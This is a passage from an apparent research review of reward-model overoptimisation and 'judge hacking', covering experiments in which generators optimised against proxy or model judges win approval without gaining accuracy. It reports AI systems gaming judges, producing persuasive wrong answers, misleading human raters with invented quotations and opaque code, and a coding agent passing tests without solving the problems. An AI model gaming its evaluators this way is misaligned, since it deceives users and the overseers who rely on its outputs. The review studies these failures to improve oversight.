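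It is less clear that a decline must come eventually. The survey, citing Khalaf and colleagues, describes a rise followed by a decline as inevitable for a broad class of selection methods. The model with normal errors shows that this isn't true for every judge. Wahi uses a small calculated example to show that the result depends heavily on which outputs the proxy overrates. When the proxy overrated rare, poor outputs, free optimisation raised true reward from 0.31 to 0.67 before it fell to 0.40, while a more restricted form ended at 0.60. When the proxy instead overrated an output that was already common, the restricted form produced a true reward of only 0.04.

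### How much of the gain is real

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* asks what share of the proxy's gain the gold score fails to confirm. Its *capture index* is

capture index = 1 − (gain in gold score / gain in proxy score)

with both scores in standard deviations of the same reference set of outputs. If optimisation raises the proxy's score by 2.0 and the gold score by 1.2, the index is 0.40. At 0 the whole gain is confirmed, at 1 none of it is, and above 1 the gold score has fallen.

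The generators and proxies have 1 to 2 billion parameters and come from three model families, Qwen, Llama and OLMo. The gold score is the average of two 8-billion-parameter reward models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama. For best-of-n, the researchers drew 256 answers per prompt from every generator.

They found no rise and fall in the gold score up to n = 256. They decided not to draw more answers, and as the table above shows, a decline could easily begin later. Training the proxy on more data greatly reduced the capture index. At n = 64, the index averaged 0.42 for proxies trained on 5,000 comparisons, 0.25 with 20,000 and 0.17 with 80,000. Whether the proxy and the outputs came from the same family mattered much less. Proxies gave outputs from their own family an unearned bonus of 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations, but the bonus was already there at n = 1 and hardly changed with selection.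 The capture index within families differed from that across families by at most 2.7 percentage points.

The previous section's theory offers a benchmark for these numbers. With normal scores whose correlation is ρ, the gold gain is ρ times the proxy gain, so the capture index should be 1 − ρ at every n. The two proxies that the researchers later used for reinforcement learning had correlations of about 0.71 with the gold score, which gives 0.29. The observed values for best-of-n at 4 nats lie on both sides of that:

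| Generator and proxy | Best-of-n at 4 nats | Reinforcement learning at 4 nats | End of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Qwen | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Qwen, Llama | 0.28 | −0.14 | 0.43 |
| Llama, Qwen | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Llama, Llama | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.66 |

So the winner's curse alone would produce roughly the unconfirmed gain seen under best-of-n, and we don't need to suppose that selection found special weaknesses in the proxy. The comparison is rough because the correlation probably includes differences between prompts, which selection can't use.

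Reinforcement learning ended well above the benchmark, but it also diverged much further, to between 112 and 261 nats. At 4 nats, its capture index was lower than best-of-n's in three of the four pairings. (The negative value means the gold score rose more than the proxy score.) The last column therefore does not show that training exploits a judge more than selection does at equal divergence.

By the end of training, the gold score had levelled off but not collapsed. In one run with a Qwen generator and a Qwen proxy, it peaked at step 370 of 600 and then stayed flat, while the capture index rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at the end. Across the runs, the gold score fell at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* attributes the lack of collapse to the penalty on KL divergence during training. The evidence for this is thin. It comes from an exploratory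 run with a weaker penalty, which lost 0.067 standard deviations, compared with at most 0.007 under stronger penalties. Gao and colleagues, who mostly trained without a penalty, found that adding one worked like stopping early and gave no better gold score at a given divergence. The gold score might still decline in a longer run.

### How good the gold model is

All of these results use the gold score to measure quality, but a gold model is trained on preferences and can score a wrong answer above a right one. In an example from Gao and colleagues, the prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten candidates, the proxy picked the right answer, "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With 30,000 candidates, the proxy picked a wrong answer, which described a pothole as a structural weakness that lets water in and damages passing vehicles. The gold model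 scored that answer higher, at 0.55.

The researchers call this the main limitation of their work. Their setup captures the mismatch between the proxy and the labels, but not between the labels and what people want. They mention earlier work in which a robot hand trained on human feedback learned only to appear to grasp a ball.

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* tests its gold score more thoroughly than most papers do. The two gold models' scores have a correlation of 0.925 on the reference outputs, and both models score the same response higher in 91.4% of 444 test pairs. Two judges from an unrelated family, Gemma 4, agreed with the gold score on 85.4% and 86.4% of those pairs. A third judge, Claude Haiku 5.5, agreed on 87.0% of the pairs it decided, but its verdict often changed when the researchers swapped the order of the responses. Counting those cases as half agreement lowers its agreement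 rate to about 79%.

These figures establish that several models have similar preferences on average. But an average agreement of 85% leaves room for systematic disagreement on exactly the outputs that optimisation produces, and there are signs of this in the same paper. The researchers also tried several ways of making training more robust, and had the Gemma judges compare each final model with the untrained one:

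| Training | Gold score | Judges prefer the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy only | 1.67 | 66.6% |
| Proxy, with gold checks where two proxies disagreed | 1.67 | 73.1% |
| Lower score of two proxies from different families | 1.78 | 61.4% |

The first two rows have the same gold score, yet the judges' preference differs by 6.5 points. In the third, the gold score is higher than with a single proxy, but the judges' preference is lower. That row rests on only two runs, which differed noticeably. Training in the second row used the gold score directly, so the gold model was not a neutral standard there. Because the judges are also models, nobody knows whether they or the gold score were closer to the truth. Still, the choice of standard can evidently change which training method appears to work better.

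### Errors that gold and proxy share

An experiment of this kind can detect only errors that the proxy doesn't share with the gold model. Suppose that a proxy's score is the sum of true quality, an error it shares with the gold model, and an error of its own, all normal and independent, with variances of 1, 0.5 and 0.5. If selection finds an output whose proxy score is 2 points above average, true quality contributes 1 point on average and each error contributes half a point. The gold score includes the quality and the shared error, so it rises by 1.5 points on average. Judged by the gold score, a quarter of the proxy's gain is error, but the true share is half. If all of the proxy's error were shared, the gap between proxy and gold would be zero no matter how bad the selected outputs were.

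Shared errors are likely, partly because the proxy learns from the gold model's labels, including the mistaken ones. Gao and colleagues warn that reward models are substantially correlated with one another, and *Rent-Seeking Language Models* cites earlier findings that reward models with the same pretraining make correlated errors. That paper's two gold models belong to one series, and in the reinforcement learning experiments they come from the same families as the proxies. The high correlation between the two gold models is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

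The problem is most acute in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* by Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), who are unusually open about it. They study creative writing and use Qwen3 models in every role. They trained a 32-billion-parameter gold model on votes on Reddit stories, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then trained proxies on the gold model's labels, some of which gave a verdict immediately while others wrote out their reasoning first. The reasoning proxies predicted the gold model's verdicts better on human-written stories. But when the researchers trained story generators against both kinds, the proxies that answered immediately led to higher peak gold ratings in seven of eight comparisons.

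The gold model also answers immediately. Raychev and colleagues suggest that fine-tuned judges may fall back on the preferences of the model they were built from when they judge unfamiliar outputs. If so, the gold model and the proxies of its own type might favour the same stories for reasons unrelated to quality. They propose comparing the gold model with its untuned version on early and late outputs, but have not done so.

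A small check with a second judge, a much larger Qwen3 model, gives some cause for concern. In two of the eight comparisons, the gold ratings differed by 135 and 269 Elo points, which correspond to expected win rates of about 69% and 82%. The second judge preferred the same side in 17 of 40 cases (43%) and 25 of 40 (63%). This does not refute the gold model, because the cases were few, the ratings were uncertain and the grading instruction differed. But the advantage has no independent confirmation, as Raychev and colleagues acknowledge.

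They also found a defect that the gold score did not reflect. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated version of the generator began with the same line. A judge that sees one pair of stories at a time cannot detect this repetition.

### The same curve with human labels

The obvious remedy for errors that models share is to have people rate the optimised outputs, which researchers did before gold models came into use. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a reward model on human comparisons of short summaries of Reddit posts. They then produced a series of generators, each optimised more strongly against that model than the last, and asked people to compare the generators' summaries with ones written by the posts' authors.

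Light optimisation improved the summaries, but with more optimisation, people's preferences fell further below the reward model's predictions until the two were negatively correlated. The curve therefore isn't an artefact of using a model as the standard, although it comes from an early version of the reward model on a single task. A separate best-of-n experiment compared reward models with ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary. Human ratings peaked sooner when summaries were selected by ROUGE, and the peak was much lower than with reward models. *RePO* also cites a 2023 user study by Dubois and colleagues as further evidence of overoptimisation with human raters.

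Human raters are a noisy standard too. In the summary experiments, they agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with each other on 73%. The task also suited human raters, because they could check a short summary against the post. Stiennon and colleagues note that made-up facts are easy to spot in this task and expect more capable systems to make subtler mistakes.

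### What carries over to open-ended tasks

A gold-model experiment needs only prompts and two reward models, so it can be run on reports, plans or research arguments as easily as on summaries. This is a major advantage over methods that need an answer key. But the results are hard to translate into a measure of persuasive falsehood, because a gold score has no natural threshold for "incorrect" and can fall for reasons unrelated to truth.

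The capture index has the same problem. When *Rent-Seeking Language Models* stripped the formatting from the outputs of the Qwen generator trained against the Qwen proxy, 35% of the unconfirmed gain disappeared, so much of what the index measured there was extra reward for headings and lists. The index also misses false answers that both models overrate, like the one about the pothole, and counts them as real improvements.

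Gold scores do contain some information about truth. The same researchers asked 300 factual questions while suggesting a wrong answer to each. The proxies gave about the same scores whether or not the response accepted the wrong answer, but the gold score was 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower when it did. On such questions, a gold model can expose falsehoods that its proxy misses.

However, these were short questions with known answers, and the gold models were several times larger than the proxies and generators they checked. No comparable experiment shows that a gold model can recognise a subtle error in a long research argument, and for the most capable generators there may be no stronger model to use as gold. Researchers could test a gold model on similar tasks that have answer keys and report its false-positive rate on the selected outputs. Without such a test, a widening gap between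 proxy and gold is a reason to have someone check the outputs, but they may still be wrong when the gap is narrow.

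## Experiments on tasks with checkable answers

On tasks with an answer key, researchers can count persuasive falsehoods directly, as long as the key is right. They can compare a final number with a reference or run a program against its tests, and neither check depends on the output's style. A gold reward model, by contrast, can share its proxy's mistakes because both respond to how an output reads.

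### The hidden-key audit

These experiments use tasks that have an answer key, but give the judge only the information it would have without one. A generator writes outputs, a judge accepts or scores them, and the researchers use the judge's verdicts to select outputs or train the generator. They use the key only to audit the results, so it must stay out of every prompt, every choice between candidates and every training signal. A judge that saw the key would look more accurate than it would be on tasks without a key, and a generator that had access to the key could write outputs to fit it.

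Zhou calls the key a "hidden anchor". For mathematics, it checks the final answer against the dataset's reference answer. For code, it is a set of unit tests, and an automatic check confirmed that no judge's prompt revealed the results. The audit questions are separate from the training questions.

### Training a model on its own verdicts

Zhou's main experiment used GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics word problems, and the small open model Qwen3-4B. In each round of self-play, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions and judged them itself. Zhou then paired accepted and rejected answers to the same question and used direct preference optimisation to train the model to favour the accepted ones. After two rounds, he audited the model on all 1,319 test questions.

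The first example in the section on theory used this model's error rates before training, when the judge–truth gap was already 51 points. Averaged over three runs, training raised the judge's pass rate from 0.72 to 0.94 while accuracy stayed near 0.20, which widened the gap by about 23 points. Nearly all of the increase in the pass rate came from wrong answers. In the run with the smallest effect, the judge's false-positive rate rose from 65% to 91%, while the rate at which it accepted correct answers hardly changed.

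Since the model judged its own answers, training might have made the judge more lenient without making the answers more convincing. To rule this out, Zhou had the original model judge wrong answers from before and after training. On a subset of 128 questions, the original model's false-positive rate rose from 0.65 to 0.89, so the answers themselves had changed. Versions with 8 and 14 billion parameters gave similar results. The accepted wrong answers were shorter on average than before and neatly laid out, but their arithmetic was faulty. Judges from other model families also accepted many of them.

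A control experiment used the same data and training method but rewarded exact matches with the reference answer instead of the judge's approval. Accuracy rose by three points, and the gap between the judge's pass rate and accuracy changed by less than one point. When the judge's approval was the reward, the pass rate rose by 14 points while accuracy stayed flat. The inflated pass rate therefore came from rewarding the judge's approval, not from this kind of training in general.

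### Where the gap stays small

The low accuracy in the main experiment was partly deliberate. Zhou turned off the model's reasoning so that there would be many errors for the judge to accept, and had the model return only a final answer and a short trace in a fixed format. The same model solves about 93% of these problems when it acts as a judge and works out its own answer. The 74-point gap therefore shows what can happen when a model is usually wrong, not how large the gap would be in ordinary use of this model on school mathematics.

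When the models could reason step by step, they started at 76% to 88% accuracy, and the gap after training was only 9 to 13 points. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that many people answer wrongly, the model started at 89% and the gap was −4 points. But the judge was not necessarily much better in these settings. In one run with reasoning, it still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training.

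Low accuracy doesn't guarantee a large gap either. On the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, the model answered 64% correctly with normal reasoning, and the gap before training was 9 points out of a possible 36. Llama-3.1-8B, which accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers at the start, also showed weaker inflation on GSM8K than Qwen3-4B.

Results can also vary between runs of the same experiment, so a single run can mislead. Zhou repeated the self-play five times with Gemma-3-12B, a model from a different family. In three runs, the gap grew from 41 points to between 56 and 63, and in the other two it did not grow at all. The runs where the gap grew also had many more answers that hit the length limit.

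### Selection without training

Selection alone can produce a similar gap. Zhou's code experiment, described at the start of the first section, used Qwen3-1.7B on recent problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. The model reasoned normally, so its low accuracy was not deliberately induced, although it is very small.

The gap was 20 points with one program per problem and 58.8 points (95% interval 51 to 67) when the judge picked from sixteen. At least 59 of every 100 returned programs were therefore persuasive falsehoods with selection, compared with at least 20 without it. The share of returned programs that passed the hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%. Two other pools of programs gave similar gaps.

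Accuracy rose very little, even though this judge could partly tell correct programs from wrong ones. On single programs, it accepted about 88% of the correct ones and 45% of the wrong ones. If all problems were equally hard and the verdicts were independent, the odds formula would predict an accuracy of roughly 42% after selection. The most likely reason for the shortfall is that the model almost never solves many of these problems. The judge may also have made the same mistake on most of the programs for a given problem. The published averages aren't enough to separate these explanations, but knowing the share of problems with at least one correct program among the sixteen would help.

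These figures also depend on easily overlooked choices. The single-program gap is 20 points when all candidates are counted and 27.5 points when only those with a readable verdict are counted. When Zhou had other judges select from the same pool, the gap ranged from −11 to +72 points. Both extremes came from Llama-3.1-8B, under the strict and lenient instructions that had also shifted its verdicts on single programs.

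A smaller test used the 30 problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for secondary-school students. Ministral-3-8B wrote sixteen answers to each problem and judged them under the strict instruction, and the gap for its picks was 35 points. This evidence is weaker because 21% of the answers hit the length limit and 32% had no readable final answer. The gap without selection was 14 points on the 300 clean answers out of 480, and it fell to 9 when Zhou counted every incomplete answer as rejected. Some gap clearly existed before selection, but the 14-point and 35-point figures come from different sets of answers.

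Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested selection with a much more capable generator, Claude Sonnet 4.6. It used debate, in which one model proposes an answer, another criticises it, the first may reply, and a weaker model acts as judge. Arcadia Alignment measured proposer accuracy, which is how often the winning answer is right, whereas much of the earlier work on debate measured how often the judge ruled correctly. Proposer accuracy is the relevant measure for persuasive falsehood because a procedure can improve the returned answers even if many of the judge's rulings are wrong.

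The group used 28 questions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had answered correctly in one to four of eight attempts. For each question, the group sampled 50 answers and simulated selection among up to twenty. Without a critic, selection on ten LiveCodeBench problems raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy, which had stayed flat in Zhou's experiment. Sonnet could solve these problems, so the judge must have scored wrong programs above correct ones on some of them. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, the same kind of selection raised accuracy by about 20 points.

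Adding a critic countered the decline on LiveCodeBench. Giving the proposer more room to think, to match the length of a debate, raised accuracy but did not prevent the decline. On formal proofs in the Lean language, a critic helped but a reply to the critic lowered accuracy. Using the most damaging of ten criticisms instead of an ordinary one made no detectable difference overall. With so few questions per task, the direction of these results is more reliable than their size. Arcadia Alignment also found that the main patterns held on another 30 questions chosen at random from those the model sometimes got right.

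### Which judges accept the most errors

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) asked whether the damage from judge hacking depends on how good the judge is or on how far its ability exceeds the generator's. Wang trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, to solve GSM8K problems against judges from several families, in 12 generator–judge pairs and 42 runs. The training method, GRPO, generates eight answers per problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The judges stayed fixed, so any rise in acceptance came from changes in the answers.

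Before training, Wang set each judge's threshold to accept 80% of correct answers. He also measured its AUC, the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, where 0.5 is chance level. The table shows the seven judges that scored the smaller generator's answers. That generator began at 33% accuracy. The last column is the published acceptance rate minus accuracy.

| Judge | AUC before training | Wrong answers accepted, before and late in training | Accuracy at step 150 | Judge–truth gap at step 150 |
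|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 16%, 47% | 33% | 25 points |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 27%, 86% | 25% | 66 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 28%, 76% | 30% | 58 points |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.829 | 27%, 89% | 21% | 73 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 45%, 91% | 11% | 80 points |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.759 | 43%, 99% | 2% | 98 points |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 45%, 99% | 9% | 91 points |

Accuracy, averaged over runs, never rose more than 0.04 above its starting point in any of the 12 pairs. Acceptance rose in all 11 pairs for which Wang recorded it. Accuracy collapsed with the weakest judges, which the simple model of selection with a yes/no judge does not predict. Unlike selection, which can only choose among outputs the generator already produces, training can move the generator towards outputs it rarely produced before.

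Most of the accepted wrong answers were ordinary bad solutions. In one problem, a child draws 5 pictures, a second draws 8 and a third draws 28. The 1.5-billion-parameter model worked out all three numbers correctly but added them to get 31 instead of 41, and the Qwen2.5 7B judge accepted the answer. Among 220 accepted answers that did not match the answer key, 127 set up the problem wrongly, 54 contained an arithmetic slip and 28 misread a quantity.

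Accuracy on the training problems rose in 11 of the 12 pairs, but this was measured on random samples, while the main measurement used each model's most likely answer. After 50 steps in one pair, sampled accuracy had risen by 23 points and the accuracy of the most likely answer by only 3.5, which could be due to chance. The samples had mostly moved closer to the answers that were already most likely before training. Comparing sampled answers before training with most likely answers afterwards would therefore show an improvement even if training had changed nothing.

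Wang also ran a control with the answer key as the reward. The larger generator gained 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judge's verdicts explain its lack of improvement when they were the reward. The smaller one gained 2.2 points, with an interval that includes zero. It hardly learned from correct rewards either, so its flat accuracy under the better judges can't be attributed to their verdicts.

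To measure how deeply training exploited a judge, Wang took the wrong answers that the judge would originally have rejected and computed what share of them it accepted late in training:

(later FPR − initial FPR) / (1 − initial FPR)

For the Qwen2.5 7B judge in the table, this share is (0.47 − 0.16) / 0.84, or 37%. Across the 12 pairs, judges with a higher initial AUC tended to have a lower share (rank correlation −0.69). The 95% interval of −0.94 to −0.14 is too narrow because the pairs share judges and generators. Within each family, the larger judge had a lower share, but size did not predict the share well across families. At 7 to 8 billion parameters, it was 37% for Qwen, 67% for Llama and 85% for OLMo.

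There is suggestive evidence against the rival explanation that the gap in ability between judge and generator determines the pace. One pair had a larger ability gap than another, yet its judge reached the halfway mark on this measure 3.5 times sooner. A second comparison also counted against this explanation. But with 12 pairs, Wang could not statistically separate the effect of AUC from that of the ability gap. Only one judge was smaller than its generator, and it solved the problems about as well as the generator did. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a weak judge overseeing a much stronger model, the case that matters most for future systems.

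Wang ran a blind test of whether the damage can be predicted before training. He compared several pre-training measurements on eight pairs, chose the one that best predicted the outcome, and fixed his predictions for three new judges before training against them. AUC put the three judges in the right order, while the chosen measurement got one of the three pairwise comparisons wrong. The test is inconclusive, since a random ordering of three judges is right one time in six. In the first eight pairs, the initial share of answers that were wrong and accepted, which Zhou proposes as a risk score, tracked the final damage better than AUC did (rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.76).

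### When generator and judge share a false premise

The experiments so far give the judge a correct statement of the problem. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Trap*, studied misleading statements. They inserted a false sentence into programming tasks, such as a claim that an input list is always sorted, but left the hidden tests unchanged. A generator wrote 64 programs per task. The judge, which had the same misleading description, wrote its own tests, and the procedure returned the program that passed the largest share of them.

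The study covers 11 combinations of model and benchmark, with five code models. The share of returned programs that passed the hidden tests fell in all 11, by 8.4 percentage points overall. The 13.8-point drop that He and colleagues highlight is the largest of the 11. They also counted "traps", tasks where the 64 programs included a correct one but the procedure returned a wrong one. Traps became more common in all 11 combinations, by 4.3 points overall, but only four of the individual increases were statistically significant.

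In their published results, about 4 points of the 8.4-point loss come from tasks where the generator no longer produced any correct program, and about 4 from correct programs that the judge passed over. Selection still helped despite the false premise, since the returned program was correct more often than the first attempt in every combination. The premise reduced first-attempt accuracy by about 11 points on average, compared with 8.4 points after selection, so selection made up for part of the loss, but less than it could have.

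The judge's tests help explain why. Of the relevant tests that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B wrote for one benchmark, 41% used an unsorted list without the false premise, compared with 22% with it. A true but irrelevant sentence had almost no effect. He and colleagues then kept one set of candidate programs fixed and removed the false sentence only from the judge's instructions, which cut traps by 3 to 8 points, depending on the judge. Using 30 tests instead of 5 made little difference, presumably because the extra tests came from the same mistaken description.

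A program that works only on sorted lists arguably does what the altered description asks and fails only the original task. The experiment therefore tests whether a judge can protect users from a mistake in their own request, which is a somewhat different problem from a judge being convinced by a generator's error. The judge also only ranks programs and doesn't accept or reject them, so the results can't be used to calculate a judge–truth gap.

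### Errors in the answer key

A key can mark a correct output as wrong or a wrong output as correct, and the two errors distort the results in opposite directions. The judge's acceptance rate doesn't depend on the key, so the error in the measured gap is simply

measured gap − true gap = correct outputs marked wrong − wrong outputs marked correct

with both terms as shares of all outputs. The false-positive rate and the number of persuasive falsehoods also depend on which of the mislabelled outputs the judge accepts. As an invented example, suppose that 600 of 1,000 outputs are correct, and that the judge accepts 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones:

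| Key | Measured accuracy | Persuasive falsehoods counted | Measured false-positive rate | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 60% | 120 | 30% | 6 points |
| Marks 5% of correct outputs wrong | 57% | 147 | 34% | 9 points |
| Marks 10% of wrong outputs correct, and the judge accepts 30% of those | 64% | 108 | 30% | 2 points |
| Marks 10% of wrong outputs correct, and the judge accepts all of those | 64% | 80 | 22% | 2 points |

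The last row is the most worrying for code, where subtle faults can escape both a test suite and a judge.

To check a final answer in mathematics, a program must first find it in the text. Wang initially required the answer to follow a marker, four hash signs, as in the training examples. During training, some models stopped using the marker, so the program counted their correct answers as wrong. In two runs, measured accuracy was 1% and 6% under this strict rule, but under a more lenient rule it did not fall from its starting level of about a third. The strict rule would therefore have added roughly 30 percentage points to the gap in those runs. Subtracting the gap measured before training would not correct this, because the program's error rate changed during training.

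The lenient rule took the last number in the text if there was no marker. This led to misreadings. For example, when an answer ended with 240 oysters "in 2 hours", the rule took 2 as the answer. An AI agent and Wang checked 300 answers that the rule had marked wrong and the judge had accepted. The stated answer was correct in 17 of them (5.7%). Twelve of those 17 came from 50 answers by the larger generator under the best judge, so parsing errors accounted for nearly a quarter of the supposed persuasive falsehoods for that pair.

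Reference answers can be disputed too. In a separate sample of 20 accepted errors from the same pair, four were correct answers that the parser had misread, and three followed a plain reading of the problem but differed from the GSM8K reference. Under the weakest Qwen judge, all 40 sampled errors were real. This makes sense because a good judge accepts few wrong answers, so the key's mistakes make up a larger share of the errors it accepts. If a system is right 90% of the time and its judge accepts 95% of correct outputs and 5% of wrong ones, only 5 of every 1,000 outputs are persuasive falsehoods. A key that wrongly rejects 2% of the correct outputs would raise the measured count to about 22.

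Zhou describes matching whole-number answers on GSM8K as unambiguous, which is slightly too strong on this evidence. Errors in the answer key hardly affect his main result, because the key would have to be wrong about most of the answers to explain a gap of 74 points. Such errors could much more easily explain the gaps of a few points in the more accurate settings.

Test suites for code can reject correct programs and accept incorrect ones. This is true of LiveCodeBench, which several of these experiments use. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) examined 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems. In nine, the tests accepted only one of several valid outputs or broke the rules stated in the problem, so a correct program could fail. The coding agent Claude Code also submitted three solutions that passed every test without solving the problem in general. Such a solution might solve small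 inputs by brute force and return 0 for all large ones, if 0 is the right answer for most of them.

Those three solutions also passed tests that the agent had never seen. Gabor and colleagues held back a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. Hiding a test stops a generator from writing code to fit it, but these tests came from the same suite as the visible ones and could share its gaps. Some honest attempts failed a single hidden test because of an edge case or slow code, so failing a hidden test doesn't prove that the agent cheated.

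Flawed tests can also be common in widely used benchmarks. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software. The audit examined 138 problems that models often failed, which make up 27.6% of the benchmark, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. At least 16% of all problems in the benchmark therefore have such tests. When a test rejects a correct repair, a judge that accepts the repair is marked wrong, which inflates both the gap and the count of persuasive falsehoods. The 59.4% rate may not hold for the remaining problems, because OpenAI audited ones that models often failed.

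Researchers can reduce these biases by having people read a random sample of the outputs on which judge and key disagree. That would have caught the parser's mistakes and many of the overly strict tests. Finding wrong outputs that the key passes also requires a sample of the outputs that both judge and key accept, where reviewers have no disagreement to guide them.

### What carries over to open-ended tasks

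When a system optimises outputs against a judge, a higher acceptance rate is no evidence of higher accuracy, and this applies to open-ended tasks too. But we can't use these experiments to estimate the size of the gap between acceptance and accuracy on an open-ended task, because it depends on the generator's accuracy and the judge's error rates, and nobody knows either for such a task.

Part of the difficulty is that a research report has no single answer to check. A mathematics answer is one number, and a judge can check it by solving the problem. Requiring the judge to commit to its own answer first sharply reduced false acceptances in Zhou's experiments, but this relies on having a single answer to compare. It also isn't clear when to call a report incorrect. If each report makes 200 independent claims and each claim has a 99% chance of being true, only about 13% of reports will contain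 no errors. Under a rule that any error makes a report false, most of them would fail, while judging only the main conclusion might pass nearly all of them.

Most of the models were also small. Wang's generators had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and Zhou's had at most 14 billion. Stronger generators make fewer errors on problems like these, but their errors may be harder to spot, and stronger judges may or may not catch them. The experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggests that selection can still favour wrong answers from a capable generator, but it covered few questions, and its judge was deliberately weaker than the generator.

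Answer keys detect only wrong final results. A correct number reached by unsound reasoning counts as right, as presumably happened with many of the answers that mathematicians rejected in Rao and colleagues' study. In a report or plan, the serious faults may be missing evidence, an exaggerated conclusion or a mistaken assumption in the original request. The false-premise experiments most closely resemble the last case, since an error in a research brief likewise reaches both the author and any reviewer who relies on the brief.

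A partial remedy is to use an answer key for the parts of an open-ended output that have checkable answers, such as calculations, code and quoted figures. This tests the judge on open-ended output, but only on errors that a program can check. Those errors may be easier for a judge to catch than a weak inference, so its false-positive rate on them could be lower than its rate on the whole output.

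## Human judges tested against known answers

Reward models learn from human preferences, and people act on what AI systems produce, so it matters how often people accept wrong outputs. Experiments on this resemble the hidden-key audit of model judges. The experimenter knows the correct answers, hides them from the judge, and compares them with the judge's verdicts on outputs from before and after optimisation. The judge has limited time or material, because otherwise a capable person could often solve the problem alone, and the experiment would provide little evidence about work that is too long or too difficult to check in full.

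### Reading and programming against the clock

Wen and colleagues used two tasks. In the reading task, from the QuALITY benchmark, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. In the programming task, from the APPS benchmark, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run it on their own test cases. Judges stated their confidence that an output was correct, and anything above 50% counted as acceptance.

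Between the two rounds of outputs, the researchers trained the models by reinforcement learning, using substitutes for human approval as the reward. For the reading task, they tried a task-specific reward model, trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and a general one, trained on people's preferences between chatbot answers. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model for the programming task. In a pilot study, people had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests.

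| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | Rise | Mistaken verdicts, before and after | Rise in approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 41.0%, 65.1% | 24.1 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, general | 46.7%, 70.2% | 23.5 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming | 29.6%, 47.9% | 18.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 14.3 points |

The paper's headline figures of 24.1% and 18.3% are percentage-point increases in how often judges accepted wrong outputs after training. In relative terms, judges accepted wrong outputs about 60% more often in those two settings, while the models' accuracy barely improved.

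Approval rose much less than the false-positive rate, especially with the task-specific reward. If about half of the answers are wrong, a 24-point rise in the false-positive rate should raise approval by about 12 points, but approval rose by only 6. So the judges had probably also begun to reject more correct answers. They ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on two-option questions, where guessing would be wrong 50% of the time.

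The false-positive rates rest on roughly 100 questions per setting, enough to make chance an unlikely explanation for differences this large. The weakest point is that there were only ten programmers. Nine of them made more mistakes after the model was trained, and a test across judges gave p = 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The judges had not reduced their effort, since the readers used their full three minutes in both conditions and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The researchers had also screened out careless applicants and those who agreed blindly with the model, so an unscreened group might have accepted more errors.

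The judges' comments suggest how the errors got past them. The original reading model's arguments sometimes switched from one answer to the other, while the trained model's arguments stayed on one side and used invented or selected quotations that seemed to support it. The trained programming model produced tangled code that the judges could not follow, so they relied on their own tests. One of these programs passed every test the judge wrote but 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. A clearer program from the original model failed the judge's first test but passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests.

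As a control, the researchers also trained models with true correctness as the reward. Accuracy rose, and the false-positive rate rose much less than under the other rewards. In the reading task, however, this training did not improve the arguments, and judges often chose "unsure", which counted as not accepting the answer. The smaller rise in that task may therefore reflect weak arguments more than better judgement.

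### The missing story

The reading experiment had a serious flaw that the original paper did not explain. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that neither reward model was given the story, so the models could score how an argument sounded but could not check it against the story. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

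During training, the generator received only the opening of each story because the code cut the text off after a few hundred tokens. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened passages, and it judged that about 86–88% of the shortened ones lacked enough information to answer the question. In most cases, then, the generator could do little more than guess and argue persuasively for its guess. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the resulting models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

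They then repaired the setup for the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the generator reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment, it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

In another run, they kept the new model and the reasoning but removed the story again. Accuracy stayed near chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the story. But accuracy no longer fell as reward rose, even though the same information was missing as in the original. This conflicts with their claim that the missing information fully explains the original pattern. A fall in accuracy is also too strict a test for persuasive falsehood, because the judge–truth gap also widens if accuracy stays flat while the judge approves more outputs.

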